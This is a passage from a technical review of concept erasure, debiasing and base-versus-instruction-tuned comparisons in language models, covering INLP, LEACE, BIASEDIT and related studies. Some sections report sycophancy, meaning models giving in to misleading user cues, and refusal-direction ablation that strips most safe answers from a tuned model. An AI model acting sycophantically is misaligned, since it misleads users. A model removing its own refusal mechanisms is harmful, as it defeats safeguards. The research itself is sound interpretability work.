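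They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original bias of 88.88% of the test words, down from 98.25% before debiasing. A second method confined gender to one coordinate during training so that users could drop it, but the classifier still reached 96.53% without that coordinate.

This is because two words keep most of their similarity when they lose one dimension out of hundreds. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

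Only some of this recoverable information is stereotype. The most female-biased words included "breastfeeding" and "mums", which any useful representation will place near each other. The experiment shows that the projection left gender information behind, but a method that removed all of it would also damage ordinary word meanings.

### Iterative nullspace projection

If one direction is not enough, a natural next step is to keep removing directions until a classifier fails. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call this iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works as follows:

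1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, such as gender, from the vectors. For two classes, it has one weight vector w.
2. Project w out of every vector, so that this classifier can no longer use them.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and remove its weight vector too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new weight vector is perpendicular to all earlier ones. The projections therefore combine into a single projection, and n rounds remove at most n dimensions for a two-class attribute.

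On word embeddings, 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Ten directions learned from data lowered it to 54.4%, while the ten differences between word pairs such as "he" and "she" lowered it only to 80.7%.

The protection holds only against linear classifiers. A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds, although another nonlinear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. One nonlinear classifier's result is therefore a poor guide to how another will perform.

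### Equal averages and LEACE

INLP often removes more dimensions than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two gender groups' average vectors hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why this works. It proves that every class has the same average vector if and only if no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. Equal averages are also equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate and every class label.

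Many transformations make the averages equal. The LEACE method (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the one that changes the vectors least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

One reads the formula from right to left. Subtract the overall average μ. Multiply by W, which rescales the data to equal variance in every direction and removes correlations ("whitening"). Apply P, which keeps only the part that covaries with the labels. Undo the whitening with W⁺, and subtract the result from x. For two classes whose averages differ by δ, with Σ the covariance matrix of the data, this simplifies to

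r(x) = x − δ [w · (x − μ)] / (w · δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

LEACE therefore measures the concept along w but subtracts it along δ. INLP does both along the classifier's weights, and mean projection does both along δ.

Suppose two groups of equal size have averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each coordinate has an overall variance of 2, and the covariance between the coordinates is 1. Then δ = (2, 0), and w points along (2, −1) because the second coordinate helps cancel noise in the first. The table compares the methods, assuming that INLP's classifier also uses this w.

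| Method | Group averages afterwards | What (3, 2) becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4) | (1.4, 2.8) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | Both (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 |
| Mean projection | Both (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| LEACE | Both (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1.5 |

One round of INLP leaves a difference between the averages, and a second round erases all the data. LEACE makes the averages equal and replaces the first coordinate with half of the second, which is the best linear estimate of the first coordinate from what remains.

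To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 of 768 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. Removing that many dimensions also makes it hard to attribute the damage to the loss of one concept.

### What a linear guarantee leaves out

Equal averages protect only against the kind of predictor in the theorem. For example, if members of one group are always at 0 and members of the other are at −1 or 1 with equal probability, both groups average 0, but a probe that squares its input separates them perfectly.

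Even a linear score can remain informative when judged by ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0, while 90% of group B score 1 and 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, yet a random member of B outranks a random member of A 90% of the time. If the groups were the same size, a cut-off at 0.5 would classify 95% of people correctly. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the error rate is not a convex loss.

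A concept can also disappear from the data as a whole but remain within parts of it. Suppose a feature is 1 for women and −1 for men among nurses, and the reverse among surgeons. If all four groups are the same size, the feature averages 0 for both men and women, but someone who knows a person's profession can still use it to tell their gender. Ravfogel and colleagues recognised this problem and, in their fairness experiments, trained each round's classifier on members of one randomly chosen profession.

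*LEACE* used BERT's vectors for short biographies to predict each person's profession. Erasing gender from the vectors lowered the profession classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also lowered the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true profession, from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158. The retrained classifier had no linear access to gender overall, so it probably used differences within professions or features associated with gender.

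Erasing nonlinear traces of a concept is harder. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network as the probe and uses its gradients to move each vector towards the probe's decision boundary. This targets only the current probe. *LEACE* notes that earlier nonlinear erasers did poorly against other types of nonlinear probe. It conjectures that no practical method can defeat all nonlinear probes without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

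### Erasing a concept at every layer

*LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases a concept from the input to every layer to stop later layers from reintroducing it. Fitting all the erasers on the intact model can fail, because the first erasure changes the activations that the second receives. Concept scrubbing therefore fits an eraser for the first layer, applies it, and runs the altered activations through that layer before fitting the next eraser.

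The table shows how scrubbing part-of-speech information from four models affects their loss, measured in bits per byte of text (lower is better). The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | Intact | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
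| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions did almost nothing, so the damage depends on which directions are removed. However, with part of speech erased, Pythia 12B predicted worse than a model that ignores context. Missing grammatical information can't explain all of that loss, because a model without it could still predict from token frequencies. Some of the loss must come from later layers receiving inputs unlike any they had in training. Erasing a stereotype would cause the same problem, though part of speech is a much broader concept.

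### Reducing bias but keeping recognition

Completely erasing information about groups is often the wrong way to reduce stereotyping, because a model still needs the factual part of it. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether they could reduce stereotyping without removing the model's ability to recognise which group a name is common in. They prompted the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to assign a race or gender to names, where there is a reasonable answer, and to professions, where there is not.

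One experiment set 100 sparse autoencoder features per layer to zero at the position just before the answer. One method selected features by their estimated effect on the answer (attribution), and another by how closely their activity tracked a demographic label (correlation). Bias was measured as the KL divergence between the model's answers about professions and a uniform distribution.

| Features removed | Change in bias about professions | Change in name accuracy |
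|---|---|---|
| Attribution, race of names | −34.2% (race) | −2.1% |
| Attribution, gender of names | −6.1% (gender) | +0.8% |

The researchers had chosen these features for their effect on recognising names, yet recognition hardly declined. Name recognition may be redundantly encoded, or the answers may have been so confident that a weaker signal made no difference. Either way, the result is more favourable than the one for GKnow, where zeroing neurons weakened both stereotypes and factual gender.

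Shan and Mueller's conclusion that stereotyping and recognition use independent mechanisms is too strong as a general claim, given their other results. Removing the features that both selection methods had in common could increase racial bias by over 95%. Removing features that correlated with race in the profession task reduced name accuracy by 14.5% and barely reduced bias. Even the successful removal for race reduced bias for engineers and sheriffs but increased it for janitors and carpenters.

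The same approach failed badly when the model had to assign education levels to professions, where the reference for measuring bias was US employment statistics instead of a uniform distribution. Removing the features with the highest attribution increased the bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost everything. Removing features chosen by correlation reduced the bias by about 31%.

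### Stereotypes and stated pronouns

A model may also use the same directions for a stereotype and for something it should keep. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a text in which a technician uses "they" and a customer uses "she", then a sentence about the technician with the pronoun left blank. A model could choose "they" by linking the technician to the stated pronoun (group binding), "she" by repeating the latest pronoun (recency), or "he" by following the stereotype.

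To find where these influences lie, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the residual stream, swaps some of the rotated coordinates with those from another text, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swap changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. The method finds a subspace that can control the answer, even if that subspace doesn't line up with any component.

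In all six models tested this way, Trinley and colleagues found a subspace for each influence. In Gemma 2 9B, at the best layers, swaps for group binding and recency had the predicted effect in every case, and swaps for the stereotype did in 90% of cases. The best layers differed between influences in most models, but in Llama 3.1 8B all three were at layer 8. The subspaces trained for group binding and stereotypes behaved alike, unlike those trained for recency, so erasing the stereotype subspace might also damage the link to a stated pronoun. They did not test this, since they swapped subspaces and did not erase them.

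They also report that the three influences together explain 91 to 99.5% of behaviour in ten models. This figure is not a share of answers but a similarity score between the model's average probabilities for "he", "she" and "they" and those from a simple formula that combines the three influences. The score is lenient. If a model split its probability 80 to 20 between two pronouns and the formula predicted 50 to 50, the similarity would still be 93%.

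Leaving out two of the three influences often made little difference. With group binding alone, scores ranged from 70% to 98%. The fit also used swaps of the entire residual stream rather than the learned subspaces, so it doesn't show that erasing those subspaces would remove 91% or more of the behaviour.

### Editing the weights

Another way to change a concept is to retrain a small part of the model so that its output no longer depends on it. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, train small editor networks to do this. An editor receives the gradient of a debiasing loss for one weight matrix and returns a change to that matrix. The training objective has two parts:

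L = KL(P_s ‖ P_a) + KL(P_a ‖ P_s) + λ KL(P_u before ‖ P_u after).

P_s, P_a and P_u are the model's probabilities for the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated versions of a StereoSet sentence. The first two terms push P_s and P_a towards equality, and the last keeps P_u at its original value. In Llama 3 8B, the editors changed only the output matrices of the last two MLPs. The table shows the effect on the stereotype score (SS) and the language modelling score (LMS).

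| Model and bias | SS before | SS after | Change in LMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, gender | 65.58 | 49.42 | −8.82 |
| GPT-2 Medium, race | 61.63 | 56.34 | −5.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, gender | 72.25 | 49.18 | −13.42 |
| Llama 3 8B, race | 65.01 | 53.51 | −11.77 |
| Llama 3 8B, religion | 60.87 | 51.13 | −10.02 |

The edits bring the stereotype score much closer to 50 than INLP, which left Llama's gender score at 68.17. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language modelling as little to none, but the language modelling score fell by 13.42 points from 95.81, which is a large drop. The edited model ranked an unrelated word above a meaningful one in nearly 18% of comparisons, up from about 4%. This loss isn't visible in StereoSet's combined score, which would rise from 53 to 81. The damage was smaller on other tests. For example, Llama's accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell from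 70.00% to 65.18%.

The researchers also appear to have computed each edit from a batch of test sentences and then scored the edited model on the same batch. That would measure how well the editor can neutralise sentences it has been given, more than how unbiased the edited model is. When they replaced the key words with synonyms, editing moved Mistral 7B's gender score further from 50, from 48.20 to 58.17.

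Editing the last layers can override every earlier copy of a stereotype, because the copies' effects all pass through those layers to reach the output. The copies remain in place, so a prompt that draws on them differently, for example by asking for a story instead of a single word, might still produce the stereotype.

### Whether locating a concept helps to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. To locate a fact, such as the country Paris is in, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the embedding of "Paris", restored the original activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then used ROME, an editing method, to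 write a false answer into one MLP layer at a time.

Locating a fact by restoration did little to predict which layer was best to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between restoration effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success across all edits, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised this to only 94.8%.

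ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain among the other layers. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits in the last layer. But the high success rate supports the paper's main point, since an edit can change a fact in almost any layer, including layers where tracing finds little of it.

Redundant storage is not needed to explain this. In the four-dimensional example, a single edit elsewhere that adds −6v cancels all three contributions. The edit doesn't change the components that wrote them or show where the information came from. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited component held the concept.

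Hase and colleagues also changed the task to match causal tracing more closely. The edit had to restore the true answer when the subject was noisy, instead of writing in a false one. Tracing then predicted the edit's success to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

Xu and colleagues found something similar for stereotypes. Their version of causal tracing pointed to MLPs in both the first and last layers, but editing the first layers harmed language modelling much more than editing the last, especially in Mistral and Llama. Tracing identified where an intervention could affect the bias, but not which intervention would leave the rest of the model intact.

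## How to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version

Instruction tuning could weaken the components that encode a stereotype, or it could leave them intact and change only how the model answers. Each component in one version has a counterpart in the other, so a researcher can compare the same measurement on both. But the two versions also need different prompts, refuse at different rates and differ in confidence, and a researcher can mistake any of these for a difference in mechanism.

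### Finding the right parent

The comparison only makes sense if the tuned model was trained from that base model. To check this, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, calculated the cosine similarity between corresponding weight matrices, which is 1 for identical matrices and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The median was 0.9999 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and its instruction-tuned version, and 0.987 for the two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. But the tuned OLMo 2 1B had a similarity of almost exactly 0 with the released base model. Its similarity with the last checkpoint from one of the runs in a later stage of pretraining was 0.995, so they used that checkpoint as the base model instead.

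Some base models have also learned from data that tuned models helped produce. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, affect models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In four of five model families, the base model followed the cue less than 4% as often as the tuned one. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, whose base version followed the cue in 5,580 cases, compared with about 3,680 for the tuned version. This may be because Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

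### Prompts and token positions

An instruction-tuned model normally receives its input in a chat template, which adds marker tokens around the user's message and before the answer. A base model has usually seen few such markers. Researchers have dealt with this in different ways:

- Gupta and colleagues gave both versions exactly the same text, prepared with the tuned version's tokenizer.
- Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, matched the wording but kept the template for the tuned version only. They also replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", because a base model has no fixed convention about who "I" refers to.
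- Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, read the tuned model's activations at the last token of the template and the base model's at a line break after the instruction.

Running the tuned model both with and without its template would separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the template. Suppose a head's effect is 0.2 in the base model on plain text, 0.3 in the tuned model on the same text, and 0.5 in the tuned model with the template. The change in weights accounts for 0.1 on plain text, and adding the template accounts for another 0.2. With only the first and last measurements, a researcher would see a change of 0.3 but couldn't tell how much of it came from the template.

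The activations also have to come from the right token position. For a stereotype about a group, the relevant activations are those just before the stereotyped word. D'Souza's neuron scores used activations at the word itself.

### Refusals, confidence and word preferences

Refusals can hide an unchanged preference. Suppose a base model gives the stereotyped answer a probability of 6% and the anti-stereotyped answer 3%. The tuned version usually declines to answer, so it gives them 0.6% and 0.3%. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.3, and hardly any generated answers will be stereotyped. But the stereotyped answer is still twice as likely as the other, so the difference between their logits is still 0.69. Researchers should report the refusal rate separately from the preference between the two answers.

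Differences in confidence can also distort the comparison. Suppose a stereotyped word leads its alternative by 2 logits, and removing a head lowers the lead by 0.5. If these are the only two options, the word's probability falls from 88.1% to 81.8%. If tuning only doubles every logit, the lead is 4, and removing the same head lowers it by 1. The probability then falls from 98.2% to 95.3%. The head's effect has doubled in logits and roughly halved in probability, although it removes a quarter of the lead in both versions. Dividing the drop in logits by the lead before removal avoids this problem, provided that lead is not close to zero.

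Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether entropy neurons explain why base and tuned models differ in confidence. These neurons have large output weights but little direct effect on the relative logits of words. They work mainly through the final normalisation, which scales all logits up or down. Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer MLP neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten with the most even effect across the vocabulary. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so they concluded that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. But they compared only weights, and the same neurons could still be more or less active after tuning.

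A preference score can also change because the model starts to favour certain words in general. Yahia and colleagues calculated the score by subtracting the average log-probability per token of an anti-stereotyped sentence from that of its stereotyped counterpart. They also added noise to the embedding of the word for the group. In the three model pairs, the noise removed between 38% and 85% of the average preference for stereotypes. Some of the remaining preference probably comes from words that are more likely whichever group is named, although the noise may not have hidden the group completely. If tuning makes a model favour "diligent" over "lazy" for everyone, the raw score will fall even if the link between the group and the trait stays the same. Comparing the amount that the noise removes from each version's score is a better test of that link.

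### Testing a probe on the other version

If a probe trained on the base model also works on the tuned one, its direction separates the same two classes in both models. Du and colleagues tested this with true and false statements on topics such as cities and chemical elements. They put four worked examples in each prompt so that the models would answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The researchers trained the probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth.

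For Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's probe worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version as that version's own probe did. On the cities dataset, their accuracies were 95.9% and 94.7%, respectively. Across the six datasets, the base model's probe ranged from 2.3 points less accurate to 3.8 points more accurate than the instruction-tuned version's own probe.

If a probe trained on the base model fails on the tuned one, the information may still be there. Suppose false and true statements score −1 and 1 in the base model but 2 and 4 in the tuned one. A cut-off at 0 then labels every statement in the tuned model as true, even though the two groups are still equally far apart. Subtracting each version's average activation first would restore the accuracy. A probe that does transfer may not be detecting the intended concept, because both versions process the same words. For example, a probe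 meant to detect stereotypes could transfer perfectly by detecting unpleasant vocabulary.

Sometimes one version provides too few examples to train on. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave in to misleading cues only 11 times, while the tuned version did so about 5,950 times. Gupta and colleagues therefore labelled each prompt by whether the tuned version gave in, ran the same prompts through the base model, and tested whether the base model's activations separated the two groups. Because the tuned version might simply give in on harder questions, they repeated the test with the cue removed as a control.

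The table gives the averages for the four families other than Qwen. Each number is the probability that a prompt where the tuned model gave in scores higher than a prompt where it resisted, so chance is 0.5.

| Cue | Tuned model | Base model | Base model, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies the signal three- to fivefold. But they measured the base signal relative to the control without a cue and the tuned signal relative to a random direction, so the two aren't directly comparable. Relative to chance, the signal for suggested answers is 0.20 in the base model and 0.33 in the tuned one, a much smaller increase. Their conclusion is more convincing for the other cues, which produced almost no signal in the base models.

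### Angles between directions

One can calculate the cosine between the two versions' directions for a concept instead of moving a probe from one to the other. Du and colleagues found high similarity for truthfulness and very low similarity for refusal. Gupta and colleagues found average cosines of only 0.04 to 0.10 for misleading cues in the four model families other than Qwen.

Such an angle is meaningful only if the two versions use the same coordinates. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) avoids comparing angles between versions because checkpoints can have arbitrarily rotated coordinate systems. That is a serious problem for models trained separately, but a tuned model starts with the coordinates of its base. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) looked for a rotation that would better align the base and tuned versions of five models. Applying it hardly changed the result of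 an experiment that combined layers from both versions (1.615 logits, against 1.609 without it). Comparing angles therefore seems reasonable when one model was tuned from the other, but this check is worth repeating for each pair.

Sampling noise also lowers the cosine between the two versions' directions. If directions estimated from two halves of the data in the base model have a cosine of only 0.6, a cosine of 0.55 between versions is little evidence of change. Even a real change in angle doesn't show that the model uses the concept differently.

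### Moving a direction between versions

Researchers can test whether a direction has the same effect in both versions by extracting it from one and adding it to, or removing it from, the activations of the other. Du and colleagues used the truthfulness direction to turn "TRUE" answers into "FALSE" ones and vice versa. They measured how much the gap between the two answers' probabilities changed, as a share of the largest possible change. In the tuned Llama model, the base model's direction scored 0.90 on the cities dataset and the tuned model's own direction scored 0.88. The difference was at most 0.04 on any dataset.

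Refusal did not transfer as well. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then removed this direction at every layer on harmful requests, or added it at one layer on harmless ones. The table shows the share of answers that began with a phrase such as "I can't". SFT (supervised fine-tuning) marks a version trained only on example answers, before any training on comparisons between answers.

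| Model | Source of direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
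| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base direction has little effect in tuned models. That fits the fully tuned model, but the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests. The base direction was also weak in the base model, where removing it lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%. A base model may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without linking that difference closely to refusal. If so, the direction may have failed to transfer more because it never controlled refusal well than because tuning changed the mechanism.

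A direction that transfers well works in both versions, but other directions may too. The test also doesn't identify which components write along that direction.

### Comparing which components matter

Researchers can also measure the effect of every component in each version, or of every layer and token position, and compare the two profiles. Du and colleagues did this for factual knowledge, using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false statement, replaced one activation with its value from the true statement, and measured how much more likely "TRUE" became relative to "FALSE". In Llama 3.1 8B, the profiles of the base and instruction-tuned versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

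This agreement is partly due to how the results were processed. The range of effects was divided into 20 equal bins and the lower ten were set to zero, which hides differences among weak effects. Differences at a single position still reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the important locations are broadly the same, but their effects may differ in size.

They also patched activations from one version into the other. Patching from the base model into the tuned model nearly always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. They infer that the base model's representations of facts still work after tuning, and that tuning adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

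Chen, Ying and colleagues compared individual attention heads in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In the tuned version, early heads carry an answer the user has stated, and late heads retrieve the answer the model will give. For each head, they measured how much of a change in the answer they could undo by replacing the head's output with its output from a run with the original question. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions, as were nine of the ten strongest late heads. Across all early heads, the correlation between the two versions on this measure was 0.68 and the slope was 1.33. For late heads, the correlation was 0.96 and the slope was 1.01.

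They conclude that tuning amplified the early heads and left the late ones almost unchanged. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. But choosing heads by their strength in the tuned model biases the comparison in its favour. The slope of 1.33 across all early heads suggests a smaller increase, and part of that may come from the chat template. Choosing heads on one set of questions and measuring them on another would remove the selection bias.

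Gupta and colleagues also found a clear signal in base models for a stated answer, though for no other cue. They concluded that susceptibility to cues comes largely from tuning, which these results seem to contradict. Much of the mechanism for registering a stated answer may exist before tuning, even if the base model rarely acts on that answer.

A comparison that only counts the important components in each layer can miss changes within layers. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tracked how bias-related MLP neurons were distributed across layers over eight post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and found almost no change, apart from a slight shift out of layer 31. The distribution would look the same if different neurons in the same layers had become bias-related. The comparison also begins after pretraining, so it does not include the base model.

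Both versions need the same ablation method, because the method affects the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared heads from a base model's circuit with heads from the circuit of a model trained further on reasoning. Replacing either group's outputs with their averages (mean ablation) lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the test hardly distinguished them. The main experiments used zero ablation, which also removes a head's average output. If tuning has enlarged that average, zero ablation will do more damage even if the part of the output that varies with the input is the same. For mean ablation, each version needs averages from its own activations on the same prompts.

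### One set of sparse features for both versions

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to compare concepts that do not correspond to single components. Galichin and colleagues trained them on base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then applied the same features to the tuned versions. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time. The share of variance that the features failed to reconstruct rose by about 5% when the input changed from pretraining text to chat text, and by another 2 to 3% when the model changed from base to tuned.

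They call their explanation feature drift. According to this hypothesis, tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and does not create new ones. To test it, they ran both versions on identical pretraining text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. Depending on the layer, these made up about 13 to 17% of tokens. They then calculated

IR = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version).

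IR ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features in each version, that means the two shared between 18 and 67. On the same tokens, the base-trained features reconstructed the tuned activation with 30 to 70% of the error from using the base activation in its place.

These numbers show that the base-trained features can describe activations that tuning has changed. But a low overlap is unsurprising on tokens chosen because their activations differ, and the figures don't cover the other 83 to 87%. The method is also biased towards finding old features, because a base-trained autoencoder has no feature for a concept that appears only after tuning. Such a concept would end up in the reconstruction error or as an odd mixture of existing features.

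In a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features in each version whose response to harmful requests most exceeded their response to harmless ones. Only five features were in both groups. They used each group to approximate the tuned model's refusal direction, then removed that approximation from the tuned model. The share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% when the features came from the tuned version, but only to about 70% when they came from the base version.

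The features selected from the tuned model clearly affect refusal. But the researchers read the two models' activations at different tokens, so the low overlap between the two sets of features may partly reflect the chat template. Selecting the tuned model's features using the base model's plain prompt format would show how much the template contributes.

### Moral framing in both versions

*Decoded but Unused* describes a case where both versions represent a concept but only one seems to use it. The experiment used 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each written once sympathetically and once in a condemning tone. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B judged whether the action in each dilemma was justified. The main measure was how much the sympathetic text raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No".

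| Measurement | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a probe for the framing | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Effect of sympathetic framing on the Yes–No gap | +0.04 logits | +12.18 logits |
| Cosine between framing and judgement directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The judgement direction is the vector that raises the logit of "Yes" relative to "No". The study calculated the angle between this direction and the framing direction separately within each version, which avoids comparing coordinates between models. In the tuned version, replacing the outputs of ten attention heads with their averages lowered the framing effect from 12.18 to 5.04 logits, while removing ten random heads made almost no difference.

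The study concludes that tuning changes how the model reads out moral framing, not whether the model represents it. The evidence for a causal route in the tuned version is good, but it is less clear that the base model represents the framing as moral, because a probe could detect the text's tone from its vocabulary.

The base model may also have failed to treat the prompt as a yes-or-no question. The reported confidence intervals imply that the framing effect had a standard deviation across dilemmas of only about 0.6 logits in the base model, compared with about 14 in the tuned one. The base model's preference between "Yes" and "No" therefore barely depended on the framing in either direction. Adding worked examples to the prompt, as Du and colleagues did, would test whether the framing still has little effect when the base model treats the prompt as a yes-or-no question.

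### Crossing early and late layers

If a difference between versions appears in the late layers, those layers may produce it on their own or only when earlier layers have also changed. Zhou's design distinguishes these possibilities by combining the early layers of either version with the late layers of either version.

Let B be the base model and D a model tuned from it. U_B and U_D are the residual streams that their early layers produce, and L_B and L_D are their late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the late part starts at layer 19. Zhou runs both models on the same text until they prefer different next tokens. With t⁺ as the tuned model's token and t⁻ as the base model's, the score for each combination is

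Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻).

All four combinations use the same final normalisation and output matrix. The effect of switching to the tuned late layers is then

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) after the base model's early layers, and

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) after the tuned model's early layers.

The interaction is

C = Δ_D − Δ_B.

If C is close to zero, the new late layers work about equally well after either version's early layers. If C is positive, they work better after the early layers they were trained with. For five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Δ_B averaged 0.759 logits and Δ_D averaged 2.439, so C was 2.439 − 0.759 = 1.680. The late layers had about 31% as much effect after the base model's early layers as after the ones they were trained with.

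Zhou also compared seven models that others had tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 1,400 prompts for each. Tulu appears three times because its developers released a checkpoint after each of three training stages.

| Tuned model | Interaction C, in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 (mathematics) | −0.535 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (reasoning) | +1.391 |
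| Meta's Instruct version | +1.570 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.646 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.732 |
| Tulu, final | +2.202 |

On mathematical prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raised the score by 3.430 logits after the base model's early layers and by 3.275 after OpenMath2's own. The interaction of −0.154 was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so a large change in late layers can work without matching changes in early layers. The subject of the training does not seem to explain the difference, since the reasoning model has an interaction close to that of Meta's Instruct version.

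Zhou trained pairs of models on identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. In each pair, one model received the format request in ordinary language and the other received it as an arbitrary code. Using codes raised the interaction between early and late layers by 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. Models can therefore learn the same answers with different degrees of dependence between these layers.

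The formula for C is symmetric in the early and late layers, so it does not show which half of the network depends on the other. Zhou measured C where the two models first disagree, which is not a typical position. At random later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large. To study stereotypes, one would set t⁺ to the stereotyped word and t⁻ to its alternative at a fixed position. But the design treats each half as a single block, so it cannot detect redundant copies of a concept within a half.

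### Comparing redundancy

To find out whether tuning changes redundancy, a researcher would remove the same components from both versions, separately and together, and compare the interactions. The following procedure would avoid most of the problems above:

1. Confirm from the weights that the two versions are parent and child. Fix the prompts, the position and the preference score, and run the tuned version with and without its template.
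2. Select components that affect the preference in either version, using half of the prompts and a method that can find spare copies, and combine the two selections into one set.
3. On the other half of the prompts, remove each component alone and then the whole set. Use the same type of ablation throughout.
4. Repeat this with random sets of the same size from the same layers.
5. Calculate the interaction in each version, in logits and as a share of the intact lead. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling the same prompts for both versions.

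The table shows why the share matters, using invented numbers for a set of four components.

| Version | Intact lead | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop | Interaction | Share of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 60% |
| Tuned, with all logits doubled | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 60% |
| Tuned, without spare copies | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 0% |

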